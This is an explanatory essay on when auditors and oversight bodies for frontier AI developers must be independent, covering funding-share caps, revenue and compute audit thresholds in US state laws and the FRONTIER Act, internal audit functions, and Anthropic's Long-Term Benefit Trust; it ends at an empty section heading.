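# Independence Thresholds for AI Oversight: When Auditors and Oversight Bodies Must Be Separate from Developers

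## What is an independence threshold for AI oversight?

An independence threshold is a measurable line, such as a level of revenue or a percentage of income, beyond which the people who check an AI company must be separate from that company or from whoever pays them. The idea comes up wherever lawmakers want outsiders to check developers, the companies that train AI models. Much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential, so outsiders usually see it only through some arrangement with the developer, which can compromise them. An oversight body is any person, team or organisation that does this checking. It has structural independence when its ownership, funding, appointment and reporting lines keep it separate from the developer, regardless of what its staff promise about their impartiality.

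### Who checks a developer, and what binds them to it

The nearest checker works inside the company. Internal audit teams have some distance from the staff who build products, and developers sometimes call them independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reject the label: an internal team, on its own, cannot give outsiders credible assurance. (Several of the co-authors work for outside evaluators, which have an interest in that conclusion.)

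A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's practices by agreement with the developer. Many are small, specialised non-profits. SecureBio, for instance, tests unreleased models for biosecurity risks. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has roughly 21 to 50 staff. Developers have mostly treated such work as optional. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's claims or supplement its expertise.

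An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government has licensed or designated to assess developers or their systems. The status is very new, and California's IVO statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designation. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want the body that grants the status to do no evaluations itself, so that it never has to judge its own work.

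The last group is public agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests, among other things, whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It has over 100 technical staff and £66m a year in funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it far larger than any of the non-profits.

Four ties can bind these bodies to the developer they check: ownership, money, appointment and access to models.

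Ownership is the clearest conflict of interest between an auditor and a developer. Many people who understand the most advanced models well enough to audit them used to work for a developer and still hold its shares. If the developer is a private company, they may be unable to sell them quickly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

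Money means fees, grants and side business. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to argue that small AI evaluators are exposed in the same way. A common partial remedy, found in both the Illinois and the California statutes, is to forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor on a flat fee may still have a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to be hired again the next year.

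That hope is stronger when the developer also chooses its own checker, because it can look for a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. The prospect of a later job at the developer influences individual evaluators in much the same way.

Reliance on the developer for access is the tie most specific to AI. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it, and one that publishes an embarrassing finding may wait a long time to be given access again. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, which should let evaluators see more. Kalkar and colleagues object that the practice still depends on the companies' goodwill.

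### Two kinds of trigger

A developer-side trigger is based on the developer's revenue, spending, or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Once a developer exceeds the threshold, it must undergo an outside audit. Illinois has enacted such a trigger in an act the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had group revenue above $500m in the preceding calendar year. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two such triggers. It would require a compliance audit for large developers and also require continuing assessment by a licensed IVO for very large ones.

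An overseer-side trigger measures the oversight body, usually by the share of its income that comes from one source. A body that crosses the threshold depends too heavily on that source and must address this dependence.

A size trigger for developers and a cap on an auditor's income from one client solve different problems. Suppose a developer with $600m in revenue hires a five-person audit firm that has no other client. The developer has met its duty to hire an outside auditor, but the firm would probably close if the contract ended. The cap would address that dependence, which the size trigger does not. But the cap doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so a company that commissions no audit can never cause a breach of it.

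### What crossing a line sets off

For the developer, the main consequence of crossing a threshold is that it must bring in an outsider. For the overseer, the possible consequences range from light to much more burdensome. The examples below come from several statutes, proposals and codes of practice. Most are triggered by a finding of conflict or poor work, so a drafter who wanted a numerical threshold to trigger them would have to specify that.

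The least demanding requirement is disclosure. SecureBio states in every public report whether it took funding for the assessment, in line with AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluation organisations wrote for its own members. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings as they see fit, but it does not change the evaluator's dependence on the funding.

The next step is safeguards, which let the relationship continue but limit what a conflicted person can work on. Evaluators step aside from an assessment if they or their immediate family own shares in the developer. People who recently left the developer wait out a cooling-off period before auditing it. Where that would leave too few experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees serve as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but never as lead auditor. The oversight body can also stop selling advice to companies it assesses.

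More serious sanctions take work away from the overseer. Kalkar and colleagues propose pausing new assignments for an IVO whose work is seriously or repeatedly deficient. A pause would also suit a body that had gradually exceeded a funding limit, since it stops the dependence from growing while the body looks for other payers. After that, the overseer may have to resign from the engagement. It may also lose its official status. California's agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO over conflicts that impair independence, and the House bill would have regulators revoke a licence when a material change compromises an IVO's independence from the AI industry.

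The highest level is separation, which changes who pays the auditors. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, developers pay into a pooled fund, and a separate administrator chooses and pays the auditors. Neither developers nor IVOs help govern the administrator.

A sensible drafter would set different thresholds for these consequences, with disclosure required at a low share of income and resignation at a much higher one. Under a single threshold, an evaluator could lose its licence because its biggest client went from 14% to 16% of its income, even though that change is weak evidence about its judgement.

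### Why drafters reach for a number

A bright-line rule sets a fixed number, while a general standard describes a condition and leaves someone to judge, case by case, whether it is met. Current American texts use numbers much more often for developers than for the people who check them. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives dollar figures for the developers it covers, while an applicant for an IVO licence must show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", a phrase that regulators would have to define. In the California text in GovBuddy, the test is whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses, though that party may pay the IVO at market rates.

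The Illinois wording shows how a standard can leave cases open. The General Assembly did not define "financial interest" in the act's list of definitions. Ordinary fees presumably do not count, because the same clause permits them. But a court could plausibly rule either way on whether an auditor that gets 90% of its income from one developer has a financial interest in that developer.

Under a 15% cap, the auditor and the developer could both check the auditor's accounts before signing a contract to see whether it would be too dependent. The cap is also easy to enforce, because an inspector needs only an income statement and doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. A number also leaves less room for pressure. Under a standard without a number, the auditor is generally the first to decide whether it has become too dependent, and it stands to lose a client by saying yes. A regulator who takes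 up the matter later will hear from the auditor and the developer, who will both want the contract to continue.

For developer-side triggers, Brundage and colleagues would define the most advanced AI by capability, as systems no more than a year behind the best available. But they grant that thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending are easier to administer and communicate, and more predictable for the companies concerned, which helps explain why regulators prefer them.

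A proxy can become a less accurate measure of the thing it stands for. Brundage and colleagues give the example of pre-training compute, the computation used in the first stage of training a language model. Early rules relied on it, but later stages of training and the computation a model uses while running have since grown in importance, so counting only the first stage misses more than it used to.

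Thresholds based on an overseer's income can also misclassify evaluators. Under a 15% cap on income from any one client, an evaluator fails if it earns 16% from a client it could replace within a month, but passes if it earns 14% from a company where its founders hope to work. Money is only one of the four ties, so an evaluator that took nothing from any developer would meet every cap on client income and still need a developer's permission to test the next model.

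A standard can cover such cases. Brundage and colleagues use one for audit revenue, which they call "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. Other fields have typically defined "material" as 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues leave the figure open for AI. A drafter can use both, with a number to settle ordinary cases and a standard to cover arrangements that stay just under it.

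### The funding share

Overseer-side thresholds need a measure of dependence, and the usual one is the funding share:

funding share of a source = income from that source and its affiliates ÷ the oversight body's total income, both over the same stated period

An evaluator with an income of $20m in one year may receive no more than $3m (15%) from any one client, $6m (30%) from any single funder, and $10m (50%) from government. These limits are similar to ones used in other fields.

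| Source | Income | Funding share | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, fees | $5m | 25% | 15% client cap | Fails |
| Developer B, fees | $2m | 10% | 15% client cap | Passes |
| One foundation, grant | $8m | 40% | 30% single-funder cap | Fails |
| Government contract | $4m | 20% | 50% government test | Passes |
| Small sources | $1m | 5% | None | – |

The evaluator therefore exceeds the client cap because of developer A and the single-funder cap because of the foundation, but it comfortably passes the government test.

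Each term in the formula can change the result. Affiliates are companies under common control, so if A owned B, the two would count as one source with a share of 35%. The period matters because contract income varies from year to year. If A's $5m was a one-off, and the evaluator had earned $15m from other sources in each of the two years before, A supplied $5m out of $50m over three years, or 10%, which passes. The denominator matters most. Accountants' limits generally refer to fees, and A pays $5m of the $7m in fees that this evaluator earns from developers, a share of 71%.

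Getting back under a cap is harder than it looks from the percentages. To reduce A's share of its income to 15% while keeping the whole contract, the evaluator would need a total income of about $33.3m, including another $13.3m from other sources. If income from other sources stayed at $15m, it would have to cut A's fees from $5m to about $2.6m.

Dropping one payer also raises the share of all the others. Without A, total income falls to $15m and the foundation's share rises from 40% to 53%. If the evaluator gives up the foundation's grant and keeps A, developer B's share rises from 10% to almost 17%, which breaches the client cap even though B's payments haven't changed. If the evaluator gives up both, the government contract makes up 57% of the remaining income, and the evaluator fails the one funder test it had passed comfortably.

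## How large must a developer be before outside audit is required?

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500m in yearly revenue. The revenue figure comes from California, where legislators settled on it the same summer they removed the audit requirement from their own bill.

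### Where the $500m line came from

In early July 2025, California's bill SB 53 covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. In its analysis for a hearing that month, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100m to avoid burdening smaller startups. It also proposed annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

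By September the bill no longer required audits, and its revenue threshold had changed to $500m. In a second *SB 53* analysis (2025), the committee attributed both changes to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry body, opposed the bill, and three more trade groups wanted amendments. The $500m threshold therefore seems to be the result of negotiation rather than an estimate of the size at which a developer becomes dangerous or can afford an audit.

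The law as enacted, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), calls a developer above both thresholds a "large frontier developer." Such a developer must publish a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a framework. With each new model, it must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess those risks. Presumably it can comply by reporting that none did.

New York's RAISE Act originally based its threshold on computing costs. It covered developers that had spent more than $5m on computing for a single advanced model and more than $100m in all, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the duties in the version that became law that December. Legislators then rewrote the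 act on California's model. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the $500m revenue threshold and does not require an audit. It also exempts New York's accredited universities for academic research, however much computing they use.

The change of measure matters because a developer spends money on computing before a model exists, but earns revenue only once it has paying customers. A laboratory that had spent $2bn on training and sold nothing would have been far above New York's original threshold, but would be below the present one.

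Illinois legislators copied California's definitions almost word for word and restored an audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor can find that the company broke its own plan but has no duty to judge whether following the plan would have kept the risk low.

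The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. Suppose a company's 2028 revenue passes $500m in March. The company qualifies only on January 1, 2029, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, and its duty to retain an auditor starts on April 1. By then it has been above the threshold for about a year without an audit duty, and it may well have released several models in that time.

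### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to committee. Like the state laws, it covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts them by gross revenue and by spending on AI development, each totaled over the preceding 36 months. The spending figure includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company books the money as an expense or as an investment.

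Over the 36 months, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50m and spent at least $1bn, while a "very large" one has had revenue above $5bn and spent at least $10bn. The thresholds for the large tier average about $17m a year in revenue and $333m a year in spending, so spending will usually determine whether a developer counts as large. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes both tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures".

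Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and notify the government of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and, normally every three months, summarise the risks from using its models internally. Once a year it must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the framework.

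A very large developer must do all this and retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to set out how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether the fixes are enough. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets penalties of up to $1m a day for a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO.

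The compliance audit would start a year after the bill became law. The IVO duty would start a year after the government first licensed an IVO able to take on a client, so a shortage of qualified assessors could postpone it indefinitely. Developers that qualify after those dates would have 90 days to comply.

For both tiers, the bill measures a developer's size on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing developer could not spend most of a year above the threshold without being covered. Because of the 36-month window, a company that spent $1bn in a single year and then cut back sharply could remain a large developer for up to three years, provided its revenue over the window stayed above $50m.

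The House bill and the state laws both count affiliates' figures, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving its research into a small subsidiary. Illinois counts any company that "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The House bill's definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly, which is probably a drafting error.

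Rep. Trahan had also sponsored an earlier discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft had a single tier, which would have required every developer with more than $500m in revenue to retain a licensed IVO to check both compliance and adequacy. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, separates the two jobs. A developer with yearly revenue of $600m and yearly AI spending of $500m would have needed an IVO under the June draft, but under the FRONTIER Act it would need only a compliance audit, from an auditor who needs no licence.

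| Law or proposal | Metric | Number | Period for money | Affiliates | Outside audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Training compute; revenue | >10^26; >$500m | Preceding calendar year | Yes | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 (enacted) | Training compute; revenue | >10^26; >$500m | Preceding calendar year | Yes | None |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted, as amended) | Training compute; revenue | >10^26; >$500m | Preceding calendar year | Yes | None |
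| FRONTIER Act, large (bill) | Training compute; revenue; AI spending | >10^26; >$50m; ≥$1bn | Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | Yes | Annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large (bill) | Training compute; revenue; AI spending | >10^26; >$5bn; ≥$10bn | Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | Yes | Annual compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Revenue | >$500m | Summary gives none | Summary gives none | Licensed IVO checks compliance and adequacy |

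If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would override the state laws on frontier-model transparency and auditing; Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. Which companies faced an audit would then depend on whether the Illinois or the federal test applied. Each of the four hypothetical developers below has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue and spending have not changed for three years.

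| Developer | Group revenue per year | AI spending per year | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without a product | $10m | $2bn | No audit | No audit |
| Growing startup | $200m | $500m | No audit | Compliance audit |
| Subsidiary of a retail group | $20bn | $200m | Compliance audit | No audit |
| Market leader | $10bn | $15bn | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and IVO |

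The retailer's subsidiary is more plausible than it looks, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs much less than $1bn. An Nvidia H100, which many developers have used for training, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140m at $2 an hour. A company could pay for several such runs in three years and stay below the federal spending threshold.

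The laboratory without a product is the more worrying case. It has spent $6bn in three years, six times the federal threshold for a large developer, but avoids an audit because its revenue over that time was $30m rather than $50m. It also doesn't have to publish a report on any models it uses only internally, because that duty arises when a developer releases a model to others. New York's original test, based on computing costs alone, would have covered all four companies.

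### Six names in place of a number

The White House has so far avoided thresholds. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

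The accord itself gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The Illinois duty begins a year later. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the same day and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January. They promised only to aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

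A list of names is quick to draw up and requires no measurement. It also avoids the odd results in the table above, since the government can invite the companies it is worried about. But a list doesn't update automatically. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models, are not on it, and a startup that caught up with the leaders next year would be outside the accord until it chose to sign. A company that has signed can presumably stop complying without breaking any law.

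Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains instead that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the major risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but the complaint seems right. The Illinois act at least forbids financial interests between auditor and developer. A signatory to the accord could hire an auditor in breach of that rule and still report that it had met the December deadline.

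### Banks, charities and online platforms

Regulators in other fields have long used size to decide when an organisation's audit function must be independent, but they have measured it in quite different ways.

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) bases its thresholds on total assets. Its rules concern the audit committee, the group of directors who deal with the outside auditor. Since January 2026, a bank with at least $1bn in assets has needed a committee on which most members are outside directors independent of management. At $5bn, all of them must be. The FDIC raised these thresholds from $500m and $1bn because inflation and growth had brought in many banks that it regarded as small. The required degree of independence rises with a bank's size, whereas the Illinois audit duty applies either in full or not at all.

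Under California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, a charity with as little as $2m in annual revenue must hire an independent accountant to audit its finances. If the charity is a corporation, it must also appoint an audit committee that excludes its staff, chief executive and treasurer. Government grants don't count towards the $2m if the government already requires the charity to account for how it spent them.

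The AI threshold in Illinois is 250 times higher than the charity threshold, though a badly run AI developer can hardly do 250 times as much harm as a badly run charity. The supply of auditors probably explains much of the difference. Any charity can find an accountant who can audit it at a modest price. Few organisations can assess an advanced AI model, which is why California's legislators were prepared to wait until 2030 for audits when they still wanted them. If so, the AI threshold ought to fall as the number of auditors grows.

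The European Union's Digital Services Act sets its audit threshold by number of users. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. That figure is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the European Commission can adjust it if the population changes. A user count tracks the harms the law targets, such as the spread of illegal content, much more closely than revenue would. A user count would suit AI less well, because a model can be dangerous before it has any users. A developer might lose control of a model that it runs only internally, or thieves might steal it.

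### Is size a good proxy for risk?

The main argument for a size test is cost. A developer has to pay the auditor's fee and have its engineers and lawyers spend time on the audit, and much of this cost is the same for a company of 50 people as for one of 5,000. Desai, whose firm would earn fees from audits, warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. California's legislature gave a similar reason in the opening findings of SB 53, which mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

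Auditors are also scarce. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful when Illinois acted. More efficient training may lower those numbers by letting developers build powerful models below the compute threshold. If compute alone triggered an audit, evaluators with a few dozen staff could not keep up. A revenue threshold limits how many developers they must audit and directs them to the companies whose models most people use.

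Size is also comparatively easy to establish. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. Under the bill's criteria for a good definition, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. None of the current metrics does well on all three. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but outsiders usually have to rely on the figure it reports. Revenue is simple, and public for listed companies, but a developer starting a training run doesn't know its revenue for the next year. Spending on AI development is predictable enough, but someone has to decide which salaries and data centres to attribute to AI, and outsiders will rarely see the accounts.

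The main objection is that the harm these laws aim to prevent does not depend on the developer's revenue. They all define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident. One listed route is helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that can do that is just as dangerous when it comes from a startup with 40 employees, and the startup probably has fewer people working on safeguards and security.

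A small company might well qualify as a frontier developer without paying for a large training run, by fine-tuning a powerful model that someone else has released for download. This is because California, New York and Illinois count the original training run together with later changes. The company's revenue would still be too low for the audit requirement to apply.

California's legislators accepted part of this objection. They wrote in another finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need new legislation. The July version of the bill went further by requiring a prompt report to the legislature if the attorney general concluded that less well-resourced developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, but it barred the attorney general from extending the rules to those developers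 without a new law.

The FRONTIER Act contains a stranger version of the same restriction. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require that official to set the size thresholds so that they cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. Yet the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. An official who found that a company just below them was building something dangerous could not lower them to cover it.

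Small developers would still face some controls under the FRONTIER Act. Whatever a developer's size, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on any of its models above the compute line that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to report incidents. Both controls depend on someone noticing the danger. An auditor or IVO might notice it early in a large company, but in a small one the government would mostly have to rely on the developer's own reports or on a whistleblower.

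The cost argument is sound, but it supports a test of ability to pay, and revenue measures that poorly in this industry. A company that can spend $140m on a training run can afford an audit, even if it has never had a customer. Development spending is a better measure, so the FRONTIER Act's $1bn spending threshold improves on a $500m revenue threshold, although $1bn is high and the additional $50m revenue test undoes part of the gain. A spending threshold still misses the startup that fine-tunes someone else's model for a few million dollars. For that company, the audit requirement would have to depend on the model's capabilities, and someone else might have to pay for the audit. New York already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its AI office, and a legislature could extend such a levy to fund audits of small developers with dangerous models.

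## Should oversight start inside the developer and separate as it matures?

Under a size threshold, a developer goes from no outside audit to a full one in a single step. Under staged separation, every developer would have some oversight from the beginning, mostly by its own staff, and the overseers would become more independent of the company as it grew.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced a trust that would elect a growing share of the company's directors, argues for starting oversight inside the developer and separating it as the company matures. It argues that a young company often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, but that checks become more important as the company matures and affects more people outside it.

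There are practical reasons too. At the start, almost everyone who understands a developer's systems works for it. A startup could hardly afford the managers, lawyers and secure computers that a separate body would need, and if it did pay for them, it would probably be the body's only source of income. Later the developer can afford outside oversight but has more reason to resist it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says Anthropic is expected to be valued at $1.5tn when it lists on the stock market, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the new pressure for profits will test the company's commitment to the public.

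Founders agree to separation most readily when they give up nothing by it, so a staged scheme has to commit the developer early to a later step that it can't easily call off.

### How internal audit works

An internal audit function is a permanent team that checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of the executives. Most listed companies have one, but in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no public sign that any leading AI developer did.

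The head of the team is usually called the chief audit executive. Under the profession's standards, the board approves this person's appointment and removal, so a manager can't dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. The team doesn't take part in the work it checks. Researchers and product staff manage the risks they create, and a risk or compliance department advises and challenges them. The chief risk officer reports the company's level of risk to the board, and the chief audit executive advises the board on how far to trust that report.

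Each year the chief audit executive proposes what to examine, based on where the largest risks seem to lie, and the board approves the plan. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence auditors need into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Suppose the auditors want to know whether thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The organisation chart shows who is responsible for protecting the weights, and the written procedures show who may open the files. Interviews and incident records may reveal that engineers share passwords to save time. Only the access logs show who has opened the files.

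In principle, internal auditors may see all of this, but every additional person with access to an AI developer's model weights is a security risk, so management has a legitimate reason to refuse. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitored sessions and isolated rooms as a compromise. If the company still withholds technical evidence, they say, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

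Schuett gives an example of what such a team might catch. Developers' safety frameworks commit them to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. An internal auditor could sit in on their meetings and read their documents. Research in other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good audit teams.

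A company can outsource its internal audit to another firm, or keep a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, an arrangement known as co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing for AI developers. One of their examples, the British online bank Monzo, complicates the idea that oversight naturally starts inside. Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A small company may find it cheaper to buy a few weeks of an auditor's time than to build a team. Monzo also had outside accountants and bank supervisors throughout, so it still had external oversight after bringing the work in-house.

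For an AI developer without such supervisors, internal audit has two serious limits. Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence the team. The team's reports also go to the board, and the public usually sees nothing, which is why Brundage and colleagues won't call it independent. Even the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessors as a complement to a developer's own staff.

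Reporting to the board also protects auditors only if the board is independent of management. In a startup whose founders control the board, an auditor who reports to the board still answers to management. Schuett notes that some of OpenAI's directors reportedly believed their chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld information from them. The board fired Altman in 2023, and some of the directors behind the decision then had to resign. They might have lost their seats even with better information, because employees and investors had sided with Altman. Staged separation therefore has to change who chooses the directors as well as what they know.

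### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to make that change gradually. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In 2023 it received a special class of stock, Class T, whose only important right is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the original schedule: the trust would elect one director out of five, then two, then three. (They helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel.)

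Under Anthropic's charter, the final step would take effect on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6bn in total, whichever came first. The funding condition gave the company some control over the timing, because its own board had to make the determination and might have been slow to do so. Even with a delay, the step would take effect by the 2027 date.

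Funding came first, and outside readers of the charter put the final step in November 2024. That step gave the trust the power to elect a majority of the board, but it took much longer to fill the seats. The trust had chosen only two of the five existing directors Anthropic listed when it appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell brought the trust's appointees to three of six. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, which gave its appointees their first majority, with four of seven seats.

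That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, when loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. loops infers from the other seats that the trust had chosen Liddell. With three directors on each side, the chief executive would normally break a tie. The trust still had its power because it could fill the vacancy, but a regulator who checked only the charter would have recorded a majority that did not exist on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, refers to a majority of the "authorized" directors, which would remain true with the seat empty.

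The trust is also only partly separate from Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees now elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They may request information, but the company can withhold it to protect customers or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic and long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public, although the trust exists partly to protect outsiders from decisions that profit the company.

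*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the share filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. So the trust has changed who appoints part of the board, but it doesn't test models or audit anyone.

### Who can undo the trust?

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect a majority of directors. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act alone, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe for an experimental structure and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

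Under an earlier version of the charter, reproduced in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the voting rules tightened one year after the final step. One route then required consent from other investors and from holders of at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The October analysis found no way for stockholders to override the trust in the amended charter, and presumed that one remained in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also reported that month that the trust's rules were undisclosed.

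In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that treats the investors' power to end the trust as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, but still judges Anthropic's structure to be better. The stock-market listing moves much of the power over the trust away from investors. A new share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and employees get a separate class of stock with votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the listing protects the trust from outside shareholders who want higher profits but leaves it exposed to the people whose decisions it is supposed to check, even though the scheme is meant to increase separation as the company matures.

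Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. The rule treats all controlling holders alike, so Anthropic is exempt from having an independent nominating committee even though the trust's control is itself meant to provide independence. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* more broadly questions whether the trust's formal powers would survive a conflict with people who have enormous sums at stake. No public case has tested this yet. The trust's schedule still seems a better model than its powers, because it committed the company to a later step while the founders were willing and set a deadline for it. Anthropic's new board committee on safety and risk, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, suggests how to apply that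 model. An internal audit team reporting to those two would be better protected from management than one reporting to a board of founders.

### Outside evaluators on the inside

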